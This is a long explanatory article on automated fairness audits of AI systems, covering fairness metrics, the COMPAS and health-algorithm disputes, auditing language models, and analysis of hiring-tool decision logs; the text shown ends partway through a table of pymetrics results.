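# Automated fairness audits of AI systems: methods, transfer across contexts, and limits

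## What an automated fairness audit does

An automated fairness audit is a test, run mostly by software, of whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. The system may be a conventional screening algorithm, which turns a table of facts about a person into a score, or a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The software collects many of the system's outputs, sorts them by group and compares the groups. Companies run these audits on their own products, as do outside academics.

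Hiring is the usual example. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), researchers gave fourteen language models a candidate's profile and a job posting, told each model to act as a hiring manager, and required a yes or no answer on whether the candidate should go on to a phone screen. This is a paired test, in which the auditor compares the outputs for two inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, here a name. The study tested two protected attributes, race and gender. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which unequal treatment is suspect or unlawful. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) give race, gender, caste and religion as examples and treat the choice as specific to each application.

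### The basic measures

Most of the vocabulary comes from a simpler situation, in which the auditor counts past decisions. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an employer's model has screened 1,000 applicants and, optimistically, that someone later determined which of them were qualified.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 200 | 250 |
| Advanced to interview | 175 | 250 |
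| Advanced and qualified | 130 | 200 |
| Advanced but not qualified | 45 | 50 |

Let A denote the group, with Y = 1 for a qualified applicant and Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision by the model. The **selection rate** is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a). It is 175/500, or 35%, for women and 50% for men. In New York City, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to calculate a selection rate for each race/ethnicity and sex category.

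The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, here 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts in US employment practice as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection procedure puts a protected group at a disadvantage. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and a smaller gap can count too. It also helps to check whether the gap could be due to chance. Here it almost certainly isn't, because chance would almost never produce a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups of 500.

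Selection rates don't measure whether the people selected were qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a firm could equalise them by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Requiring equal rates, a condition called demographic parity, can also rule out a perfectly accurate model. In the example, the base rate, meaning the share of a group that truly has the quality in question, is 40% for women and 50% for men, so a model that made no mistakes would select the two groups at different rates.

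Their alternative compares errors. The **true positive rate** is the share of qualified people who get a yes, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a): 130/200 = 65% for women, 200/250 = 80% for men. The **false positive rate** is the share of unqualified people who get a yes, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a): 45/300 = 15% for women, 50/250 = 20% for men. A model satisfies **equalized odds** when both rates match across groups:

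Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

This model fails both conditions, by 15 points and 5 points. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. Testing either criterion requires the true outcome Y, which is an obstacle in hiring because an employer seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

**Calibration** applies when the model gives each applicant a score S between 0 and 1. It requires that applicants with the same score be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group, so Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) should be equal across groups at every value s. Suppose 40 men and 30 women scored 0.7, and 28 of the men (70%) but only 18 of the women (60%) turned out to be qualified. The score then overrates women at that level, even though the same model passes over more of the qualified women than of the qualified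 men. Fairness measures can therefore conflict on the same data.

**Counterfactual fairness** concerns one person at a time. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

X stands for the other facts on file, U for background traits that nobody observes directly, and the arrow for setting the attribute to a given value. If a particular woman has a 60% chance of a yes and would have had a 75% chance as a man, the model is unfair to her by 15 percentage points. Estimating her chance as a man takes a causal model, a set of equations for everything the attribute influences, because as a man she might have gone to a different school and held different jobs. A paired test changes only the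 name on the résumé, so it needs no causal model and is much easier to run, but it detects less. If a model marks down career breaks, for example, it will mark down both résumés in a pair equally, and the test will miss the disadvantage to women even if they take most of the breaks.

Hiding an attribute such as race from a model does not guarantee that the model treats groups fairly. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, tend to prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even though it never records race. Hardt and colleagues point out that other features often contain enough information to predict the hidden attribute. An auditor therefore has to examine the model's outcomes as well as its inputs.

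### Which harm, and to whom

All of these measures concern decisions about people. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly, as when a screening model rejects qualified women. Representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans a group, repeats a stereotype about it or leaves it out. A model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman causes this kind of harm without making a decision about anyone.

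Researchers have often cited allocational harm as a motive but measured representational harm. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the rest measured stereotypes and speculated about the effect on résumé filtering. The survey is old now, and paired hiring audits do measure decisions, but the mismatch it documents is easy to repeat. Some harms also don't fit clearly into either category. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) treat quality-of-service harm, where a product works worse for some people, as a separate category, while Blodgett and colleagues count such differences in performance as representational harm.

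An audit can test whether a model is fair to third parties, such as job applicants it judges at someone else's request, or to its own users. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) examine fairness toward the user, which they call first-person fairness. They observe that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. One test of first-person fairness is whether a user named Mary gets the same career advice as one named John.

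In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) combine this distinction with the type of task, prediction or text generation, to get four categories. Résumé screening is a prediction about a third party, and a reference letter is a text about one. In the first-person categories, a personalised ranking is a prediction for the user, and tutoring or career guidance is a text for the user. They argue that a score in one category can't substitute for a score in another. For example, a model might never recommend against a Black applicant but still give vaguer medical advice to users whose names suggest low status, which a hiring audit would not detect.

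### What is different about a language model

A conventional classifier returns a number or a label, but a large language model returns free text, which auditors must decide how to score before they can count anything. They can avoid this by restricting the answer, as the hiring study did by limiting it to a single word. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest scoring richness of vocabulary, hedging, which points the answer covers, whether the stated facts change, and any figure the model recommends, such as a salary. Software can compute some of these directly. For others, auditors use a judge model, a second language model that labels or grades the first one's answers.

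The output also varies at random, even when the prompt and the name stay the same, so a single pair of answers can't show that the name made a difference. Suppose a model approves a résumé 62 times in 100 under the name Emily and 54 times in 100 under the name Lakisha. If the name had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. Eloundou and colleagues net out this random variation by counting how often a pair of answers fits a harmful stereotype and subtracting how often it runs the other way.

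A prompt's wording can also affect the results, sometimes more than the name does. One of the researchers' test prompts asked ChatGPT for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects shifted with the user's name, but this difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". An auditor who tried only one of these phrasings would have been confident in a conclusion that depended on which one they happened to choose.

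The form of the question has a similar effect in hiring. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 résumés for 14 job roles through four models and asked for verdicts in six formats, including yes or no, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected real differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. In the two-candidate format, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one the model chose. They found little or no bias by name, whether the names signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste. They also cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects, so a small gap found with only one prompt format may not be reliable.

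### What software does and what people decide

Much of the work in an audit is repetitive enough to automate. A program can write or collect the inputs, produce a version of each for every group, send them to the system, score the outputs, compute the metric, and repeat the process a month later.

*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a package that runs most of these steps in sequence. The user supplies a list of prompts and a connection to a model. The software first searches the prompts for words that reveal a protected attribute. If it finds any, it creates matched prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, generates answers to both versions, and calculates how similar the answers are in sentiment and overall. It also runs classifiers on the output to detect toxic and stereotyped language. All of this works through black-box access, meaning that the auditor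 can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights or training data.

The user still has to supply the prompts. Bouchard and colleagues designed the package this way because a model's behaviour depends on the task, so a standard set of questions can misrepresent a system used to summarise insurance claims. The user also chooses which attribute to test. The built-in word lists cover gender and race or ethnicity, so someone who wants to test for age or caste has to write their own. Names are harder to interpret because they rarely signal only one attribute. Abeliuk and colleagues give the Chilean example of María Quispe, a name that conveys both ethnicity and social status, and they advise reading any effect as a response to the combination.

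Then someone has to pick the metric, the comparison group and the size of gap that counts as a problem. Software can compute all the metrics, but that is of limited help. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, tested their toolkit with data scientists and policymakers before release, and both groups complained of too many metrics and no guidance on which one fitted their problem. The team responded with a decision tree that leads from the type of intervention to a metric. Missed cases matter most if the system hands out help, and false alarms matter most if it hands out punishment. Someone still has to say which of these the system does, and someone has to act on the result. Weerts and colleagues hold that no toolkit can guarantee fairness and that the right response to an audit is sometimes not to deploy the system.

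### From field experiments to toolkits

Paired testing is older than the software it is now used to audit. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent fictitious applications to real employers. Applications with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit of hiring software as the same experiment with the matching algorithm replacing the employer.

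Fairness toolkits developed separately, among people who worked with classifiers and tables of data. FairTest and Themis appeared in 2017. Aequitas followed in May 2018 with a website where policymakers could upload decisions and get a bias report. Later that year IBM released AI Fairness 360, with more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Fairlearn began at Microsoft in May 2018 and became independent in 2021. Its central tool takes the true outcomes, the predictions and a column of group labels, and calculates any chosen metric for each group. These packages still suit a language model that sorts cases into categories, but they are of little use when the output is a paragraph. Developers have since built other tools for that, including LangFair, from the health company CVS Health.

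Scale explains much of the push to automate audits. Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, told a US court that its tools had been involved in the rejection of 1.1 billion applications, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Audits have also grown, partly because covering several occupations and several combinations of race and gender multiplies the number of cases. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from a résumé study by Wilson and Caliskan, which produced about 9 million data points by having three models score sets of 80 equally qualified candidates against job descriptions in nine occupations.

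Detecting rare effects takes samples of this size. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs on random English prompts, so a person who read a thousand pairs would expect to find less than one. They used a judge model to compare hundreds of thousands. Audits also need to be repeated because the models change. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for fifty candidates in each of ten jobs and had nine models, including some of the writers, screen them. If every screener read every letter, that makes 49,500 verdicts. The team designed the procedure so that others could run it again on the next set of models.

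## Choosing which kind of unfairness to measure

When two groups have different base rates, a model that does well on one fairness metric will usually do badly on another. This conflict is mathematical, so better software can't remove it, and someone has to decide which kind of error is worse for the people involved. They also have to decide whether the model predicts the right thing, because a model can pass a fairness test while predicting the wrong thing.

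### Why the metrics conflict

The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of a model's positive predictions that turn out to be correct. The false negative rate, or FNR, is the share of truly positive people whom the model misses, so it equals one minus the true positive rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates these two quantities to the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate p:

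FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are truly positive, and the model correctly identifies (1 − FNR) × pN of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect positive predictions for every correct one, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct positive predictions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate.

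Suppose a model has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Correct positive predictions | 400 | 160 |
| All positive predictions | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

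A truly negative person in group A is four times as likely to get a false positive as one in group B, even though positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups. The developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% to match group A's, but group B would then have 160 false positives alongside its 160 true positives, and its PPV would fall to 50%. If a model finds any of the positives, all three values can match across groups only when the base rates match or the model makes no false positives.

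*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for models that output a probability. The result concerns three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are truly positive. The average score of truly positive people, y, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of truly negative people, x. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Unless prediction is perfect, this gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p), and since x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too. The proof applies to any method of producing scores, including human judgment.

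### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants, according to findings quoted in mathbabe's *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016). The developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued that the tool had predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups. ProPublica's own figures supported the parity claim, since about 60% of both Black and white defendants rated higher risk reoffended.

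The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which ones should be used to judge fairness. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, equal PPV meant that the error rates had to differ too, though not necessarily in this way. Under the identity, if COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mostly because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

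Chouldechova's base rates are probably too high because she followed ProPublica's data processing. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found an error in that processing that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changes PPV, the measure Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### What the theorems leave open

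Most auditors don't need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Whether this rules out approximate fairness in practice depends largely on how big a gap an auditor will accept.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, worked this out for different tolerances. For false positives, false negatives and overall accuracy, they derive a formula for the share of all possible error-rate combinations that stay within a tolerance γ when the base rates differ by ε:

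share = 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, the share is 75%. With a gap of 10 points, every combination qualifies. Replacing accuracy with PPV leaves no simple formula, so they counted solutions by computer. At a 5-point tolerance, they still found many solutions wherever the base-rate gap was under 20 points, especially when base rates were near 50%.

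The hiring example in the previous section, where 50% of men and 40% of women were qualified, falls well within this range. A model with a PPV of 82% for men and 78% for women, and true positive rates of 79% and 81%, would have false positive rates of about 17% and 15%. Because no gap exceeds 4 percentage points, an employer might reasonably call the model fair on all three measures, although no imperfect model of this kind could make all three exactly equal across the two groups.

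Results varied across the 16 prediction tasks that Bell and colleagues drew from five real datasets. For each task, they tested whether some selection of people would meet all three limits without lowering PPV. For predicting employment in New York, where the base rates for men and women differ by 4 points, they could do this for a selection of any size. For a Ukrainian school test in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students, they couldn't do it at all. They also failed when comparing male and female students on the Ukrainian-language test, where the gap was only 6 points but the male rate was 2.5 times the female rate. Intersectional groups can make this harder, because splitting men and women further by race can widen the largest base-rate gap but can't narrow it.

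The researchers in these experiments knew the true outcomes when they made their selections. They showed that a fair selection exists, but a model working from a student's records might not be able to find it. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) offer more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of existing models and improved demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with little loss of performance. An auditor who finds a large gap on one metric therefore shouldn't accept the impossibility theorem as an explanation without checking the base rates and the tolerance.

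If a serious conflict remains, the best guide is the harm each error does. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of anyone whom COMPAS rates as higher risk. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve more extra time on average than white defendants. Chouldechova shows that the difference equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates, this is 22% of a year, or more than two and a half months. False positive rates therefore matter a lot in this case, but if a high score instead brings help, missed cases matter more.

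Calibration matters most when a person reads the score and acts on it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 means a higher risk in one group than in another, a judge has a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race. Cost estimates alone don't settle which measure to use. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. But the victims of later crimes bear the cost of a missed reoffender, while the defendant bears the cost of a false alarm, so someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's.

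### When the model predicts the wrong thing

All of these metrics depend on the assumption that the outcome in the data is correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and give them extra care. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

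The algorithm was fair by that standard and would have passed an audit of calibration against its own target, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the researchers also had the patients' medical records, and at the 97th percentile of scores Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' need for care. Their lower costs were probably due to barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors treated them.

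To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation did not retrain the algorithm, but people often quote these figures as the result of giving it a better target, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

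In a separate test, the researchers trained one model to predict total costs and another to predict active chronic conditions, using the same kind of data and again leaving out race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the health model, a large improvement but far short of the simulated figure. The health model was less useful for controlling spending, since the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

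The same problem can affect the base rates in the impossibility theorems. COMPAS data record arrests, which depend partly on where police look for crime. Hiring models often learn from managers' ratings, and a biased manager's ratings will make one group look less qualified than it is. An auditor who treats those ratings as the truth could find equal error rates, pass the model, and miss the bias. The best check is to compare the recorded outcome with an independent measure, if one exists, as the researchers did with medical records.

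### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Unlike COMPAS and the health algorithm, which each had one task, a large language model has no fixed task or population. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can guarantee such a model is fair in general, even on a single metric. It gives four reasons, some stronger than others.

Fairness through unawareness means keeping a protected attribute out of a model's data. This can't work for a language model, because its training text is full of such attributes and the model can infer more of them from how people write. Deleting them also damages the text. For instance, if a story says that Alice's childhood in Portugal made her South American trip easier, deleting Portugal removes the explanation. Auditors lose little by giving up this approach, because hiding an attribute doesn't guarantee fairness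 in conventional models either.

The paper's next point is about fairness to the people who produce content. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving them comparable exposure. If a chatbot answers a question about roasting coffee directly, nobody visits the websites, and equal exposure is meaningless. This is a problem for publishers, but it has little bearing on whether the chatbot treats job applicants equally, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

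Anthis and colleagues mainly argue that fairness depends on context. Group fairness metrics compare rates within a population, but a language model has no single population, and they cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all possible populations. The relevant attributes also change with the task, so they object to fair representations, a method that removes information about a protected attribute from a model's internal representation of a person. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor needs it to consider sex and pregnancy. Removing every attribute that might be sensitive in some context would make the model useless, and they argue that current techniques can't remove an attribute only where it does harm.

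This rules out certifying that a model is fair everywhere, but an audit could still find, for example, that a model screening nurses' applications in Ohio has true positive rates within 5 points of each other across groups. A company that deploys a model usually knows the task and can sample the population. Whether developers could remove an attribute selectively is also an engineering question, and the answer could change.

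Finally, combining two fair systems doesn't always produce a fair one. Suppose an applicant must pass two screening tools, and each tool accepts half of the men and half of the women. If both tools accept the same men but different women, half of the men get through and none of the women do. The example is extreme, but any product built from several models can have this problem. The remedy is to audit the final decision as well as each model.

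Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that nobody has measured how far language models can partly satisfy these metrics in real settings. The missing measurements matter because they also claim that conflicting group metrics can't hold together in real environments "even to an approximation". Results from Bell and colleagues contradict that claim for many datasets with moderate base-rate gaps. It is fair to call a universal guarantee of fairness impossible, but the word overstates the difficulty for a single, well-defined use.

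Their proposals fit that reading. They want developers to share information on how people use their models and how the models respond, since outsiders otherwise have to guess which tests are realistic. They want evaluations tied to a particular use and harm, and they doubt that trick tests, such as checking which pronoun a model assigns to a doctor, provide much evidence that a model is fair or unfair. Because there are far too many contexts to study by hand, they suggest using AI to simulate user queries and judge the responses against a fairness rubric, alongside input from the people affected. They admit that this risks "bias all the way down", because an AI auditor may have the same blind spots as the model it tests.

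### When equal treatment is the mistake

Most fairness tests of language models count any difference in how groups are treated as bias, but different treatment is sometimes correct. US law has required men but not women to register for the military draft, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Jewish candidates. A model that insists on equal treatment in these cases gives a wrong answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "difference awareness" for the ability to treat groups differently where appropriate. It reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32 of them.

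"Fairness through Difference Awareness" introduces eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of the questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of those that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Both measures are needed because a model that always distinguished between groups could score well on difference awareness while also doing so where it shouldn't.

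In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had near-perfect scores on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Telling larger models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness, and some reversed correct factual answers, for example by denying that women were overrepresented in an occupation where they were. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

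It is less clear why the models fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models may recognise the differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They first asked each model whether group membership should matter to a question, and then asked for its answer. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, this two-step prompt gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but much of the error moved to the first step. Group membership should have mattered in half of the questions, but GPT-5.6-Luna judged that it did in 97% of questions about representation in occupations and 11% of questions about cultural appropriation. On two of the four benchmarks, giving models the correct answer to the first question barely changed their final answers. The scores evidently depend a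 good deal on how the auditor structures the prompt.

Choosing a measure also involves a disagreement about values that no prompt can settle. Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on a view of what is right. For example, whether the law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates is a descriptive question. Whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts is a normative one, and someone who opposes affirmative action would mark the benchmark's "correct" answer as wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that match their own commitments and not to average scores across benchmarks.

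A medical example depends less on values. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) compared versions of a risk algorithm with and without race. Patients' family histories go unreported at different rates by race, so the same entry on a form can mean different things. The race-blind version underestimated Black participants' risk. They made up 66.1% of the half of participants it ranked as highest risk, compared with 74.4% under the race-adjusted version, which was also better calibrated. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have flagged the race-adjusted version as biased, even though it was more accurate.

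### What to write down before the audit

An auditor should make these choices in writing before seeing any results. The metrics conflict, and there are so many that almost any model will pass one of them, so an auditor who chooses afterwards may be tempted to pick a metric the model passed. The record should also cover matters outside the statistics. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of a consequential system to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The answers below are for a hypothetical résumé screener.

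| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What decision does the system affect, and in which population? | Who gets a phone interview for warehouse jobs in Ohio |
| What does the system predict, and who chose that target? | Managers' ratings of past hires; the vendor chose it |
| How could the target differ from the real aim? | Managers may underrate older workers, so compare ratings with output records |
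| Which groups will the audit compare? | Sex, race, age over 40, and their combinations |
| Which error is worse, and who bears it? | Rejecting a qualified applicant, who loses the chance of a job |
| Which metric follows from that, and which may differ? | True positive rates should match; PPV may differ |
| How large a gap is acceptable? | 5 percentage points |
| Where should the system treat groups differently? | Only where an applicant needs a disability accommodation |
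| Who controls the system and can change it? | The vendor; the contract gives the employer access for testing |
| Who can contest a decision, and what happens if the audit fails? | Applicants can request human review; the employer suspends the tool |

Some of these answers will be impractical. This employer wants to compare true positive rates but will never learn how most of the rejected applicants would have performed. It could put a random sample of them through the phone interview anyway, or compare selection rates instead and state in the report that those rates can't show whether the tool is rejecting qualified people.

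## Auditing from records of real decisions

Screening software usually keeps a record of every applicant it assessed, including those it rejected. If auditors can identify each applicant's demographic group, they can use that record to calculate selection rates and impact ratios. The record also covers actual decisions about real people, whereas a paired test only simulates such decisions.

### From a decision log to a result

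In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) audited the logs of pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants with online games. Their procedure works for most decision logs.

The auditors first had to define which scores counted as selection. The pymetrics models give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Some employers split the scores into three or five tiers instead, so the same log can give different selection rates depending on the cutoff the auditor chooses. The best cutoff is the score below which an applicant is unlikely to advance.

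The next step is to define the applicant pool. It should include everyone the tool assessed, because a pool of only interviewees leaves out the people the tool rejected. The researchers removed test models, duplicates and applications that never got a score. They then added each applicant's self-reported race and calculated selection rates and impact ratios.

An impact ratio doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance, so they combined the four-fifths rule with a two-sample z-test. Let s₁ and n₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants for the group of interest, and s₂ and n₂ the same figures for the most selected group. The test calculates the overall selection rate p̂, then divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

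p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₂ − s₁)/√[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the two groups had the same underlying selection rate, chance would produce a gap with a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time. A position shows adverse impact if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

In the earlier hiring example, with rates of 35% for 500 women and 50% for 500 men, z is 4.8. With only 20 women and 20 men, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be 0.96, so the gap could easily be chance. In large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Selection rates of 57% and 58% in two groups of 100,000 give a z of 4.5, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. Requiring both conditions screens out both cases. But it also lets a small employer pass with a badly biased tool, since rates of 35% and 50% don't reach significance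 until each group has about 84 applicants.

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, but had not issued a final rule when the article appeared. The calculation remains a useful screen for large disparities, whatever the rule's legal status.

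### How pooling hides a disparity

The auditor then repeats the calculation for each job, site or employer. Suppose one vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply to each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 for B |
| Job Y | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 for A |
| Both jobs | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1 |

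Each job shows adverse impact, with a z of 4.4, but the pooled selection rate is 65% for both groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Recommending more applicants for warehouse jobs doesn't help an applicant rejected for a finance job.

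Pooling data across jobs can also produce a disparity that no single job has. Suppose the tool accepts 80% of applicants for job X and 20% for job Y, with no difference between groups. If 800 of 1,000 people in group A apply for job X and the rest for job Y, while group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%. The impact ratio is 0.47 even though the tool treats the groups identically at each job. Someone might still want to know why group B applies mostly for the job that is harder to get, but changing the tool wouldn't fix that.

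Splitting the data also leaves fewer applicants to test in each part. The position is the natural unit, since people apply for positions and the US guidelines use them. The researchers tested a group at a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The pymetrics data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random profiles in its database. It recommends about 58% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejections because a position gets 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read.

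The pooled selection rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had reported similar pooled results. Testing each position separately gave different results.

| | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of group's applications sent to them |
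|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
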